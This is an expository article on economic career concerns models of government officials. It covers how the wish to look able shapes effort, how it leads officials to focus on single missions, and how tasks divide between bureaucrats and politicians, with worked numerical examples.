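# Career Concerns Models of Government Officials and Mission-Oriented Behavior

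## What is a career concern, and why does it matter so much in government?

A career concern is a person's interest in how their performance now affects other people's opinion of their ability, and so the jobs they can get later. Career concerns models, a branch of the economics of incentives, describe how this interest leads people to work hard or to favor one kind of work over another. Economists first studied career concerns in company managers and later in government officials, most of whom earn much the same salary whatever they achieve. The models offer an explanation for an old complaint about public agencies, that their staff concentrate on one task and neglect others that are equally part of the job.

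*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) uses the example of a lawyer at the US Department of Justice who decides which cases to bring. The lawyer can try to win as many cases as possible, or can select and argue cases according to sound economic principles, which may mean fewer wins. Suppose the lawyer earns a fixed salary, with no bonus for either approach, and hopes for a promotion or an offer from a private firm. The choice may still affect the lawyer's career prospects.

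The lawyer wants to demonstrate talent (θ), the lasting ability that will carry over to the next job. In the basic model, neither the lawyer nor the people watching know how talented the lawyer is, and they all start with the same rough guess when the lawyer is new to the job. Effort (a) is the work and attention the lawyer puts in, which the lawyer finds burdensome and nobody else sees directly. Outsiders see only performance (y), the record of cases won and lost, which depends on talent, effort and luck. "The market" means everyone whose opinion of the lawyer decides the lawyer's future, including the head of the division, other agencies and law firms. A lawyer stays late to prepare a case in the hope that the market will attribute some of the resulting win to talent.

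An explicit incentive is a reward that a rule or contract fixes in advance and ties to measured results, such as a bonus for each case won. The better job that may follow from a good record is an implicit incentive, because no contract promises it and it depends on others revising their opinion of the official. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) list piece rates, bonuses and stock options as explicit incentives. They consider implicit incentives equally important in practice and particularly strong in government, where elections, promotions and later jobs in the private sector give officials major reasons to work hard.

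Implicit incentives can work where explicit ones cannot because good performance is easier to recognize than to define in advance. Everyone in the division may recognize a well-chosen case, but it is harder to write a contract that specifies, before the year begins, what will count as one, or to prove to a third party that the lawyer met the standard. The basic model therefore assumes that everyone can observe performance but no contract can refer to it. The employer pays a fixed wage, and the market rewards good performance later.

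### Why performance pay is weak in government

Few agencies pay their staff by results, and those that do usually tie only a small part of pay to them. Tirole tried to derive this from the same principles that explain pay in private firms, rather than take it for granted as a peculiarity of the public sector. He insisted that the differences he found between the sectors were of degree.

A company's owners can tell its managers to maximize profit and tie their bonuses to earnings or the share price. A government agency typically has many goals. Governments often step in because pursuing profit alone would give poor results, so agency officials have to attend to things like pollution or the interests of consumers. Even with many goals, a contract could reward the weighted total as easily as it rewards profit if someone could measure each goal and state how much it should count.

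In practice, governments can neither measure officials' results reliably nor set the right weights on them in a pay scheme. Tirole asked who could put reliable numbers on the State Department's success in promoting the "long-range security and well-being of the United States". Even for the regulator of a monopoly, whose task of keeping prices reasonable sounds concrete, a trained statistician would struggle to isolate the regulator's contribution to consumers' welfare. Setting the weights is also hard. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency have to reduce pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even if both the pollution and the cost are measurable, an assumption Tirole made while admitting that it might be heroic, what counts as reasonable depends on the available technology, unemployment and even atmospheric conditions. Nobody can write all of these contingencies into a pay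 scheme. A scheme that covers only what is measurable also draws effort away from the rest, as when a tax collector on commission brings in more money and antagonizes the taxpayers.

Many agencies are even harder to evaluate because there is no similar organization to compare them with. The board of General Motors can compare its managers' results with Ford's to separate bad management from a bad year for cars. Supervisors at the US tax service can compare one collector with another, but the service as a whole can be compared only with tax services in other countries. Tirole himself pointed out that this argument has limits, since public schools and hospitals may face private competitors, cities and states compete with each other, and several agencies pursue the same drug dealers. Where such comparisons exist, his account gives less reason to expect weak performance pay.

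The remaining reasons concern the people on whose behalf an official acts, whom economists call principals. Shareholders broadly and consistently want the firm to be worth more, but citizens disagree with each other, and what a majority of them wants changes over time. A reward for a long-term choice may look legitimate today but mistaken after the next election, so a promise of that reward is hard to keep. Citizens are also scattered. A company may have a large shareholder or a bank with a strong interest in watching its managers, whereas the legislators who oversee an agency have their own incentives. Voters can remove a government, but that is a cumbersome way to discipline one agency's managers, and they may do it because their tastes have changed rather than because anyone performed badly.

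Besley and Ghatak (2003), in *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services*, explain more exactly how answering to several parties weakens incentives. A teacher answers to parents, the head of the school and education officials. If they all care about the same task, each has a reason to let the others reward the teacher for it. If they care about rival tasks, each wants to reward the teacher for doing more of one and less of another, so the rewards partly cancel out. In both cases, the teacher has weaker incentives than if the three had set them together.

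Together these arguments are plausible, but they rest on examples, and Tirole described part of the case as "very informal". There is also another explanation. Besley and Ghatak's later paper, *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, shows that bonuses would be smaller in public service even if the work were no harder to measure, as long as the people who choose it care about its results. Their employer has less need to pay for effort they would make anyway.

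If explicit incentives are weak, something else has to motivate officials to work. One possibility is closer supervision, which officials already get a good deal of. Tirole cites an observation that the director of the FBI met with congressional committees more than eighteen times a year, and an estimate that the manager of a US weapons program spends thirty to fifty percent of the working day defending it inside the Defense Department and before Congress. The other possibility is career concerns, which Tirole thought were perhaps the main motivation for both civil servants and politicians.

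### When a career concern is strong enough to matter

A hope of promotion does not always change how someone works. From the basic model Tirole drew four conditions under which it will.

Career concerns depend on performance being visible to people who can help the official's career. An intelligence analyst whose best work stays secret may impress a superior but will struggle to impress a private employer, and so has reason to care most about the superior's opinion. Elected politicians need to impress voters, who see different evidence of performance than a superior or private employer would.

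These people must also be able to learn something about the official's ability in future tasks from what they see. This is the hardest condition to meet, because it depends partly on what the official was trying to do. If the Justice Department lawyer only wants to win, the economic quality of the cases is a poor guide to the lawyer's talent as an economic thinker. Superiors and law firms who understand this will ignore the economic quality of the cases, so the lawyer has no reason to improve it.

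Career concerns affect officials only if they care about the future. Economists represent this with a discount factor (δ), the weight between 0 and 1 that someone gives to a reward one period in the future. The weight hardly matters for an official who plans to retire next year and won't need a reputation to get another job. It matters a lot for a young government lawyer who expects to move to a firm in three years.

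Finally, making an impression must not demand too much effort from the official. If a noticeably better record requires a punishing workload, most people will settle for an ordinary one.

A government lawyer with a public trial record and a private bar hiring nearby meets all four conditions fairly well. A prison officer probably does not, at least for rehabilitating inmates, because few outsiders could tell which officer had contributed to it. The conditions determine whether a career concern will produce effort, but not where that effort goes. Tirole was explicit that officials may choose the wrong task for society, or put too much or too little effort into the right one.

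### What a mission is

Economists borrowed the word "mission", which they use for the task that officials settle on, from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose *Bureaucracy* (1989) is a descriptive study of how American agencies behave. Wilson divided an agency's people into three levels. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), operators do the basic work on the front line, managers act as a buffer between the front line and politics, and executives guard the organization's turf. In Wilson's definition, quoted by Besley and Ghatak, an agency has a mission when it has a culture "that is widely shared and warmly endorsed by operators and managers alike".

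In career concerns models, a mission is only the task, or mix of tasks, that officials actually put their effort into and that others judge them by. It may differ from the goals in the agency's founding statute, and nobody has to believe in it. The Justice Department lawyer could privately think a high number of wins is a foolish goal and still pursue it, because law firms look at that number.

Wilson thought that a strong mission was valuable but led staff to give only perfunctory attention to anything outside it. His examples, in a passage that Tirole quotes at length, include diplomats with little interest in the security of their embassies, and admirals who rose by serving on aircraft carriers and do not press for more minesweepers. In a review of Wilson's book, the blogger davekasten collects cases in which agencies resisted new work altogether. Staff at the Social Security Administration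 had cheerfully accepted evening and weekend hours to get pension checks out, but when Congress gave them the job of deciding who was disabled enough to receive benefits, they missed deadlines and morale collapsed. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because its agents could not "solve" drug trafficking as they could a kidnapping.

These cases are hard to reconcile with an older economic view, associated with William Niskanen and Gordon Tullock, that bureaucrats try to make their agencies as large as possible. An official with a career concern might well turn down a bigger budget. A solved kidnapping is a visible success that reflects on the people who solved it, while a decade of drug enforcement may produce nothing comparable. Tirole conjectured that officials are more likely to refuse tasks when they do not know how good they would be at them. But pride in solving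 cases, or fear of corruption or scandal, would also lead the FBI to refuse drug enforcement. Tirole left open whether culture clashes, competition for resources or fear of closer oversight might better explain such refusals.

Wilson would probably have been wary of career concerns models. He doubted that "anything worth calling 'organization theory' will ever exist", as davekasten quotes him, and he rejected the idea that agencies consistently maximize some common objective. The models do not depend on that idea, however. In them, only individual officials pursue an objective, which is their own future, and the agency's behavior results from their choices.

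### From company managers to public agencies

Research on career concerns began with the question of what disciplines managers in large corporations, where shareholders who spread their money across many firms have little reason to supervise any one of them. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the labor market provides much of this discipline. He compared the manager to the coach of a team, who may lose no pay during a bad season but whose future wages depend on how the season goes, because past success and failure are information about talent.

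Bengt Holmström turned this argument into a mathematical model in a 1982 paper, which was published in a journal in 1999. The model shows how much effort reputation produces, and the result is less reassuring than Fama's. In the simple version that Tirole presents, the official puts in the amount of effort that is best for society only if future rewards count as much as present ones.

Tirole applied the model to government in a lecture at Oxford in April 1992, drawing on work in progress with Mathias Dewatripont. Besley and Ghatak credit the published version of the lecture as the first paper to explore what Wilson's ideas about missions imply for the theory of incentives. Ian Jewitt later joined the work with Dewatripont, which appeared in 1999 as a pair of papers. Part I is a general analysis of how the information that reaches the market changes the strength of a career concern. *The Economics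 of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) deals with government agencies. Its central result is that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders are unsure which missions the officials are pursuing.

These models all make what Besley and Ghatak call standard motivational assumptions. Officials care about their rewards and the effort they must exert, and have no particular attachment to embassies, minesweepers or justice. Any single-mindedness in the models therefore comes from officials' desire to look able to potential employers. An AI system that selects cases or drafts briefs on request may have the same vague goals as a government lawyer and serve the same principals who disagree with one another, but it draws no salary and has no next job to hope for. If career concerns produce the narrow missions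 and neglected duties of public agencies, it is an open question how much of either would remain when such a system does the work.

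## How does the wish to look able make an official work?

The simplest version of Holmström's model has two periods. For the Justice Department lawyer, they could be the years spent bringing cases for the government and the job that follows. Dewatripont and colleagues write performance in the first period as

y = θ + a + ε

which is the sum of the lawyer's talent, effort and noise (ε). Noise means luck and anything else that affects the record without coming from the lawyer, such as a sympathetic judge. Talent and noise both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Everyone knows the average talent of people who take this job, written θ̄, and its variance σθ², which measures how widely they differ. Noise averages zero and has variance σε². Effort costs the lawyer ψ(a), and each additional unit costs more than the one before.

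The department pays a fixed wage in the first period. In the second, employers compete for the lawyer, so the wage rises to match the talent they expect the lawyer to have. The lawyer makes no effort in this period because no later job depends on it.

### How employers read the record

Employers cannot see effort, but they know what the lawyer stands to gain and can work out how hard someone in that position would choose to work. Call this amount a*. Employers subtract it from performance, which leaves talent plus noise. An unusually good record is probably partly luck, so they move only part of the way from the average toward the new evidence:

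expected talent = θ̄ + λ(y − a* − θ̄), where λ = σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

The weight λ is the share of the variation in performance that comes from talent. It is close to 1 when people differ greatly in talent and luck matters little, and close to 0 in the opposite case.

One more unit of effort raises performance by one unit and so raises the expected second wage by λ. Seen from the first period, that gain is worth δλ. The lawyer works harder until the cost of a little more effort, written ψ'(a), reaches this amount. In equilibrium,

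ψ'(a*) = δσθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

which Dewatripont and colleagues derive as a special case of a more general condition on the covariance between talent and what the record reveals about effort.

Suppose effort costs a²/2, so its marginal cost is a. Let δ be 0.9 and both variances 1. Then λ is 0.5 and the lawyer chooses an effort of 0.45. The efficient effort is 1, where the marginal cost equals the one unit of performance that each unit of effort adds. If the noise variance rises to 3, perhaps because judges become less predictable, λ falls to 0.25 and effort to 0.225. The public's net gain, which is the performance that effort adds minus the cost of effort, is about 70 percent of its maximum in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

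Tirole's simple version has no noise, so λ is 1 and only discounting reduces effort. With noise, two-period effort is too low even for an official who cares about the future as much as the present.

### Why the official fools nobody and still cannot stop

Employers expect an effort of 0.45 and subtract 0.45, so their estimate of talent is right on average. The lawyer's expected second wage is therefore the same as it would be if lawyers made no effort and nobody expected any.

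But a lawyer who stopped working would do worse. Employers would still subtract 0.45 from the record, because they could not see that the lawyer had been idle. On average they would underestimate the lawyer's talent by 0.225, which would reduce discounted wages by 0.2025. Idleness would save only 0.10125 in the cost of effort. The lawyer would also do worse by working harder than expected. Raising effort from 0.45 to 1 would add 0.2475 to discounted wages but about 0.4 to the cost of effort. Holmström compared this to a rat race, in which people have to keep up with what others expect of them just to avoid looking worse than they are.

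The effort is not wasted, since the cases are better prepared. It just does nothing, on average, for the purpose that motivates it.

This reasoning depends on the lawyer's talent being uncertain. If everyone already knew it, λ would be zero and a good record would not change anyone's estimate of it. The lawyer must also be uncertain about it, because lawyers who knew their own talent might work hard to signal it, and employers would then have to interpret effort as well as results.

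The incentive to work can weaken when employers also see colleagues' records. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, extends the two-period model to several people whose talents are related, for example because one agency recruited and trained them all. A colleague's success then reflects well on the lawyer, since it suggests a strong cohort. But the more employers learn from colleagues, the less they rely on the lawyer's own record. If two lawyers' talents have a correlation of 0.5, employers see both records, and the other numbers stay as before, the weight on the lawyer's own record falls from 0.5 to about 0.47, and effort falls from 0.45 to 0.42. Yildirim calls this reputational free-riding.

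### Longer careers

A good impression raises the wage only once in the two-period model, but it can do so year after year in a longer career, so Holmström also studied a career with no fixed end. He first assumed that talent never changes. Employers then learn more about a worker's talent each year, and one more result hardly alters their opinion of someone they have watched for decades, so effort is highest at the start and fades toward zero.

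With δ at 0.9 and both variances at 1, effort is 1.56 in the first year, 1.23 in the second and 1.04 in the third. In the fourth year it drops below the efficient level of 1, and by the twentieth it is 0.32. New officials overwork because a unit of effort in the first year raises the wage by one half in the second year, one third in the third, one quarter in the fourth and so on. Even after discounting, these gains add up to more than the one unit of performance the effort produces. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, a survey of research on pay and promotion, calls it inefficient but intuitive that people work too hard while the market is still assessing them and not hard enough once its opinion is hard to change.

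As evidence for this, Holmström cited a 1981 study by Medoff and Abraham, which compared age groups within the same job categories and found signs that younger people were more productive. He admitted that the evidence was not overwhelming. A gap like this could also have other causes, such as younger workers having more recent training.

Effort need not die out if talent changes over time. A litigator may lose touch with new areas of law, or become better at handling juries. Holmström let talent shift by a random amount each period, with variance ση². Old results then go out of date, and employers always have something left to learn. Eventually the process settles into a steady state in which employers put a constant weight μ on their previous opinion and the remaining 1 − μ on the latest result. Effort then satisfies

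ψ'(a*) = δ(1 − μ) / (1 − δμ)

The formula adds up the wage gains from one unit of effort. Next year's wage rises by 1 − μ. The year after, employers retain a fraction μ of that improvement, so the gain is μ(1 − μ), then μ²(1 − μ), and so on. Without discounting, the gains add up to 1, so the official eventually receives full credit for the effort. Discounting reduces the total because some of the credit arrives late.

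With the discount factor still at 0.9, if noise and the yearly change in talent both have a variance of 1, μ is about 0.38 and effort settles at 0.85. If the variance of the yearly change in talent is 0.01 instead, employers give more weight to their old opinions, so μ rises to about 0.90 and effort settles at only 0.46.

Holmström's Proposition 1 gives the general result that steady-state effort never exceeds the efficient level. Effort equals that level if the official values the future as much as the present (δ = 1), performance is somewhat noisy, and talent changes over time. It comes closer to that level when the official gives more weight to the future, talent changes more, or performance measures talent more accurately.

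A new official usually has a shorter track record than one in the steady state, so effort starts above its long-run level and declines toward it. When performance is very noisy compared with the changes in talent, the decline can take a large part of a career.

### How much of Fama's claim survives

Fama argued that the labor market could discipline managers without any incentive contract. Proposition 1 shows that he was right in a narrow case, where the manager does not discount the future, talent keeps changing, and the career has run long enough to reach the steady state. Without discounting, even tiny changes in talent lead to fully efficient effort, but if talent never changes, effort disappears. Holmström found this jump striking. It vanishes if managers discount the future even slightly, and slow change in talent then means low effort.

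The result also depends on performance being the sum of effort and talent. If the two multiply instead, so that an hour's work by a gifted lawyer achieves more than an hour by a mediocre one, the wish to look able makes people work too hard when others think highly of them and too little when others think poorly of them.

Promotion creates a similar problem. Organizations tend to give their most important jobs, where talent matters more, to the people who seem most able. A slightly better reputation can therefore bring a much better position. Officials then overwork because the reward for impressing people exceeds the value of the work that impressed them. Holmström compared them to students who study hard for grades in a school that teaches nothing useful. This would be likely in an agency where many junior staff compete for a few influential posts.

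Finally, a reputation offers no insurance. A manager who dislikes risk bears the full cost of a bad year that was nobody's fault, whereas a contract could share it. Holmström concluded that efficiency required quite restrictive conditions, and he expected explicit contracts to remain important. (He also showed that career concerns could distort the risks that managers take.)

### Performance pay near the end of a career

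An employer that can offer bonuses can use them to make up for a weak career concern. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, showed that the best contract takes account of the total incentive, which combines the implicit incentive from career concerns with the explicit one from pay. Suppose the lawyer's employer could pay for each unit of performance and wanted an effort of 1. In the first period of the earlier example, the career concern supplies 0.45, so the bonus has to supply 0.55. In the last period there is no career concern, so the bonus has to supply the full 1. This example leaves out the employee's dislike of uncertain pay, which makes large bonuses expensive. Performance pay should therefore be strongest for people close to retirement.

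Gibbons and Murphy tested this on chief executives and found the predicted pattern in the relation between their pay and their companies' stock market performance. Gibbons mentions similar findings by Gompers and Lerner for venture capitalists. However, executives' explicit incentives are small in absolute terms. Gibbons reports Jensen and Murphy's estimate that the chief executive of a typical large US firm gained at most three dollars for every additional thousand dollars of the firm's value.

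The executive data support the model only indirectly, because they show how companies set pay. Companies could raise performance pay late in a career because they believe that ambition fades, whether or not it does. The finding still matters for government. An agency that pays fixed salaries has no bonus to increase, so if the model is right, nothing replaces the career concerns of an official about to retire.

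The rule about retirement also has an exception. *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2004) describes a hospital doctor who can treat more patients or spend longer with each one. The hospital can pay for the number of patients. It cannot write a contract for quality, but other doctors notice quality, so career concerns encourage it. Early in a career, these concerns may be so strong that the doctor treats too few patients. The hospital then has to pay more per patient to restore the balance, so performance pay may be highest for the youngest doctors. Gibbons and Murphy's result assumes that a contract can reward a single measure of everything the employer wants, which public agencies rarely have.

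### When expectations decide whether people work

In the additive model, the lawyer's best effort does not depend on how much effort employers expect. Employers subtract whatever effort they expect, and another unit of performance still improves their opinion of the lawyer by λ, so there is only one equilibrium. Dewatripont and colleagues showed that there can be more than one when effort and talent multiply, and Gan and Li (2026), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, worked out how an employer should respond.

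Suppose half of officials are able and half are not, and each has a project that either succeeds or fails. Without effort, every official has a 10 percent chance of success. With effort, the chance rises to 80 percent for able officials and 20 percent for the others, an average increase of 40 percentage points. Effort lowers an official's payoff by 0.2, and the payoff is 1 higher when outsiders are certain the official is able than when they are certain the official is not.

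If outsiders expect effort, they conclude after a success that the official is 80 percent likely to be able, and after a failure only 20 percent. Success therefore leaves the official's reputation 0.6 higher than failure would. Effort brings an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, which outweighs the burden of working, so the official works. But if outsiders expect no effort, they attribute success to luck, so it doesn't improve the official's reputation and the official has no reason to work. In both cases the expectation proves correct. Two agencies with the same staff and the same task could therefore differ permanently in how hard people work because outsiders expect different levels of effort from them.

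An employer that can pay bonuses can rule out the bad equilibrium. A bonus of just over 0.5 for each success makes effort worthwhile whatever outsiders think, but Gan and Li show that it is cheaper to offer different bonuses to people who look identical on paper. If half the staff are offered just over 0.5, outsiders know that those people will work, so they treat success as evidence of ability. Success is then worth at least 0.36 in reputation to anyone on the staff, and a bonus of about 0.14 is enough to make the other half work. The average bonus falls from 0.5 to about 0.32, and using more bonus levels reduces it further.

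The scheme works only if outsiders know the range of bonuses but not which bonus each person received. Gan and Li suggest that it may explain why similar workers in one firm earn different amounts. They predict larger differences where careers matter more, but this has not yet been tested. An agency limited to uniform salaries cannot use the scheme, so it has less protection against a self-sustaining reputation for idleness.

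### Career officials and elected politicians

Some people who make public decisions want to keep their office rather than move to a better job. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2007) asked whether a bureaucrat or a politician should be in charge of a given task. Their bureaucrat is a top official, such as a central bank governor, who wants to look able to professional peers and future employers. Their politician wants to be reelected. Both work with the same technology, y = θ + a + ε, and neither knows their own ability.

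The two differ in what they maximize. The career official maximizes expected perceived talent, so every improvement in performance raises the official's payoff. Without discounting, effort satisfies ψ'(a) = σθ²/(σθ² + σε²), which is the lawyer's condition with δ set to 1.

The politician maximizes the probability of passing a threshold. Voters compare the incumbent with an unknown challenger, whom they expect to have average talent and make the usual effort. They reelect the incumbent if performance is at least as good as that. A landslide is worth no more to the politician than a narrow win, so effort pays only if it turns a narrow defeat into a victory. How often this happens depends on how likely a close result is, which is the height of the bell curve of θ + ε at its center. If holding office is worth 1, effort satisfies

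ψ'(a) = 1 / √(2π(σθ² + σε²))

With effort again costing a²/2, the two conditions give these results:

| Talent variance | Noise variance | Effort of career official | Effort of politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

When talent varies more, a good record is better evidence of ability, so the career official works harder to produce one. The politician works less hard, because more elections are won or lost by a large margin whatever the candidate does. More noise in the record discourages both, so difficulty in judging performance is not in itself a reason to choose one over the other.

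The career official's lead in the first row depends on how much the politician is assumed to value office. If office were worth 2, the politician's effort would be 0.56 in the first row, more than the career official's 0.50. In the second row it would be 0.36, still well below the career official's 0.80. With other numbers, the career official's effort would still rise from the first row to the second, and the politician's would still fall.

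### Which tasks to delegate

Alesina and Tabellini concluded that career officials should handle tasks for which ability matters more than effort, or for which people are very unsure whether the person in charge has the ability. Anyone can do a simple job, so doing it well proves little. Officials can show more ability in technical work such as setting interest rates or managing the public debt, and governments do often give this work to unelected officials. Foreign policy fits this pattern less well, because politicians keep control of it even though it is complex and leaders surely differ in their ability to conduct it.

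A companion paper, *Bureaucrats or politicians? Part II* (2008), adds criteria that help explain this exception. Politicians are the better choice when the public's wishes are uncertain and policy has to follow them, or when one decision affects many others and the losers need compensation. An earlier draft of the two papers, Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2004), cites how much Americans' foreign policy preferences changed after September 11, 2001. An official following instructions from before the attacks would have been pursuing goals the public no longer held.

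Career officials do better when politicians would be tempted to sacrifice the long term to win the next election, or to break a promise that was sensible when they made it. A promise of low inflation is the standard example, because a government can briefly raise employment by breaking it. Career officials are also preferable when a small group with a lot at stake would pressure a politician, although the 2004 draft makes an exception for countries where weak laws allow widespread corruption.

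A politician who divides money between groups can use it to buy votes. If there are three voters and the politician needs the support of two, he can split the whole budget between those two and give the third nothing. The two would risk losing their share under a challenger whose plans they don't know, so they will reelect even a somewhat incompetent incumbent, who can therefore work less. A career official has no need to buy votes and would make the same effort as before, but might divide the money arbitrarily. Voters who dislike risk should therefore delegate the task only if they can instruct the official to be fair and trust him to do it. Alesina and Tabellini mention India, where an independent Finance Commission and a more political Planning Commission both distributed money to the states. Stuti Khemani found that the independent body's transfers were more consistent with the equity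 goals set in advance.

These are criteria for what would serve the public, but politicians often decide what to delegate, and they have other reasons for their choices. According to the 2004 draft, they will keep tasks that attract campaign contributions or bribes and delegate risky ones so that someone else takes the blame for failure. They will never give up redistribution, because it helps them build a majority. Central banks set interest rates while legislatures set taxes, but this is weak evidence that governments follow the public-interest criteria, because politicians pursuing their own interests could choose the same division.

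Alesina and Tabellini confined their argument to the top of the bureaucracy. They noted that looking able may matter little where jobs are secure and promotion goes by seniority, as at many lower levels. But they thought the reward for looking able need not be another job. They were sure that Alan Greenspan, who retired after leading the US Federal Reserve, still cared what people thought of his ability to manage monetary policy.

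## Why would an ambitious official settle on a single mission?

In the basic model, effort and talent add up, so even an idle official's record reflects the official's talent. In much government work, however, nobody can judge an official's talent for a task that the official ignores. Tirole therefore multiplied effort and talent instead:

y = θa

Talent is now never negative, and its average is still θ̄. The model leaves out luck for the moment. As before, outsiders see only performance, and the second wage equals the talent they expect the official to have.

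Suppose outsiders expect no effort. Performance is then zero whatever the official's talent, so outsiders learn nothing from the record and the second wage is θ̄ for everyone. The official would gain nothing from effort and so makes none, as outsiders expected. Tirole called this the unfocused equilibrium.

It leaves open what outsiders would conclude if an official surprised them by working. Tirole first assumed, arbitrarily, that they would take a surprising success as a sign of below-average talent. He thought it might be more satisfactory to put noise back in, so that y = θa + ε. Outsiders who expect no effort then attribute any good result to luck, as in Gan and Li's example.

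Now suppose outsiders expect an effort of a*. They divide performance by a* to estimate talent, so an official who chooses effort a will look, on average, like someone with talent θ̄a/a*. The official works until the marginal cost of effort, ψ'(a), equals the discounted gain from looking better, δθ̄/a*. Outsiders are right only if the official ends up choosing a*, which requires

a*ψ'(a*) = δθ̄

In this focused equilibrium, the official takes the task seriously and outsiders pay attention to the results.

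Let effort again cost a²/2, with δ at 0.9 and average talent at 1. The condition becomes a*² = 0.9, so effort is about 0.95. This is the only positive level of effort that the official would choose if outsiders expected it. If they expected 0.5, each unit of effort would add 1.8 to discounted wages, and the official would choose 1.8. If they expected 2, the official would choose 0.45.

The efficient effort is 1, so the focused equilibrium gives the public nearly everything it could want. The official, however, would be better off without a mission. With one, the official's payoff above the fixed first wage is 0.90 in expected future wages minus 0.45 in effort, or 0.45. Without one, it is 0.90, because outsiders still expect average talent and there is no effort to subtract. But once outsiders expect a mission, the official will still choose to pursue it, because an idle official would look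 entirely talentless and lose 0.90 in wages to save 0.45 in effort.

This preference depends on the first wage being the same with or without a mission, which Tirole considered a good approximation for civil servants. If the employer also paid for expected performance in the first period, it would pay 0.95 to someone with a mission and nothing to someone without one. The totals would then be 1.40 and 0.90, and the employee would prefer to have a mission because it would commit them to working.

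### Two tasks and one reputation

Most agencies have several tasks, so career concerns affect where officials direct their effort as well as how much they exert. Tirole gave the example of students who can work on mathematics, Latin or both, which are equally difficult and worthwhile. If universities select students by their mathematics grades, students neglect Latin. Latin grades are then a poor measure of ability, because students didn't try, and universities are right to ignore them. An officer in charge of a weapons program may be in a similar position. If superiors judge officers by whether their programs start and survive, officers have little reason to control costs, and their cost records are then a poor measure of their talent.

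For the Justice Department lawyer, let task 1 be winning cases and task 2 be choosing cases that make economic sense. The same talent helps with both:

y₁ = θa₁ + ε₁ and y₂ = θa₂ + ε₂

The two noise terms have the same variance, σε², and all the random variables are normally distributed. Tirole's version of this example fixes total effort. Here the lawyer chooses it, at a cost of (a₁ + a₂)²/2, so the model also determines how hard the lawyer works.

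Outsiders who expect efforts a₁* and a₂* estimate talent by giving each result a weight of

aₖ*σθ² / [σε² + (a₁*² + a₂*²)σθ²]

where k is 1 or 2. The denominator is the same for both tasks, so the weights are proportional to the effort that outsiders expect on each.

If outsiders expect the lawyer to put all of the effort into winning, they give no weight to economic quality, and the lawyer has no reason to work on it. This is a single-mission equilibrium. In another, outsiders look only at economic quality and the lawyer neglects winning.

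An uneven split of effort is unstable. If outsiders expected 70 percent of it to go into winning, they would give wins more weight than economic quality, and the lawyer would do better to put everything into winning. Only an even split, called the composite mission, is stable, because outsiders then give both results the same weight and the lawyer cannot do better by dividing effort differently.

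The composite mission also produces less total effort. With talent variance at 1, noise variance at 0.25 and the other numbers as before, the lawyer's total effort is 0.81 with a single mission and 0.63 with a composite one. Effort makes differences in talent easier to distinguish from noise, and it does this better when it is concentrated. If the noise variance rises to 0.5, a single mission still produces effort of 0.63, but a composite mission cannot produce any. Without noise, both would produce 0.95.

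Tirole pointed out that the composite mission in his example is also "quite unstable". Suppose some lawyers slightly prefer the courtroom and others slightly prefer economic analysis, and outsiders do not know who prefers what. When both results count equally, even a tiny preference leads each lawyer to put all their effort into one task. Outsiders who assumed an even split would be wrong about every lawyer. They would have to interpret the lawyers' records differently, and the composite mission would disappear. This is a problem for the public, which usually wants both tasks done.

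### When outsiders cannot tell which mission it is

An agency has a fuzzy mission if half its lawyers concentrate on winning and half on economics, and outsiders cannot tell which lawyer is doing which. Each lawyer still works on only one task, as with a single mission, but outsiders have to guess which one from the results.

A simple example shows why this weakens effort. Suppose half of lawyers are able. An able lawyer has an 80 percent chance of success at a task that gets full attention. In every other case, meaning a less able lawyer or a neglected task, the chance is 20 percent. After seeing the results, outsiders would judge the probability that the lawyer is able as follows:

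| Results | Outsiders know the mission is winning | Outsiders do not know the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Success at both tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Success at winning only | 80% | 68% |
| Success at economics only | 20% | 68% |
| Success at neither | 20% | 20% |

When the mission is fuzzy, a lawyer who succeeds only at winning gets less credit, because the lawyer may have been concentrating on economics and won by luck. A lawyer who tries to win and fails may still get credit for an accidental success at economics. Effort therefore changes the lawyer's reputation less. On average, it raises the estimated probability that the lawyer is able by 18 percentage points when outsiders know the mission, and by 12 when they do not. Tirole reported the same pattern in the examples he had worked out with Dewatripont, where the market gives neither full credit for a good performance nor full stigma for a bad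 one.

Lawyers in this example still concentrate on one task because the first success raises outsiders' estimate the most, from 20 to 68 percent. A second success raises it only to 80 percent. If dividing attention equally gave an able lawyer a 50 percent chance of success at each task, the estimate would average 59 percent, compared with 62 percent for an able lawyer who concentrated on one.

Tirole used a more extreme case to show that a composite mission may not exist. Officials with low ability fail at everything, so a single success proves high ability and a second adds nothing. Officials then concentrate on one task to improve their chance of at least one success. However, this depends on how much they can achieve with divided attention. If full attention gives an able official an 80 percent chance of success and half attention gives 40 percent, the chance of at least one success is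 80 percent with concentration and 64 percent with an even split. If half attention still gives 60 percent, the even split gives 84 percent and officials would do better to divide their time.

A composite mission is also possible when only success at both tasks demonstrates ability. Suppose any competent lawyer could either choose cases well or win badly chosen ones, but only a talented lawyer could win well-chosen cases. Lawyers would then have to attempt both tasks to look talented, and outsiders would have good reason to look at both results.

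### Dividing up the work

In their 1999 paper on government agencies, Dewatripont and colleagues found that officials have stronger incentives when they specialize, and that a profession can give an agency a sense of mission. They also concluded that officials in agencies with multiple missions have weaker incentives, and that these agencies receive less autonomy as a result. A natural reason is that overseers who cannot rely on career concerns to motivate officials need to supervise them more.

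In the two-task example, specialization raises total effort. Two lawyers with composite missions exert a total effort of about 1.3. If the department makes one responsible only for winning and the other only for economic quality, the total rises to about 1.6, and neither task goes undone. This assumes that two people can do the tasks separately, which is doubtful when both concern the same case.

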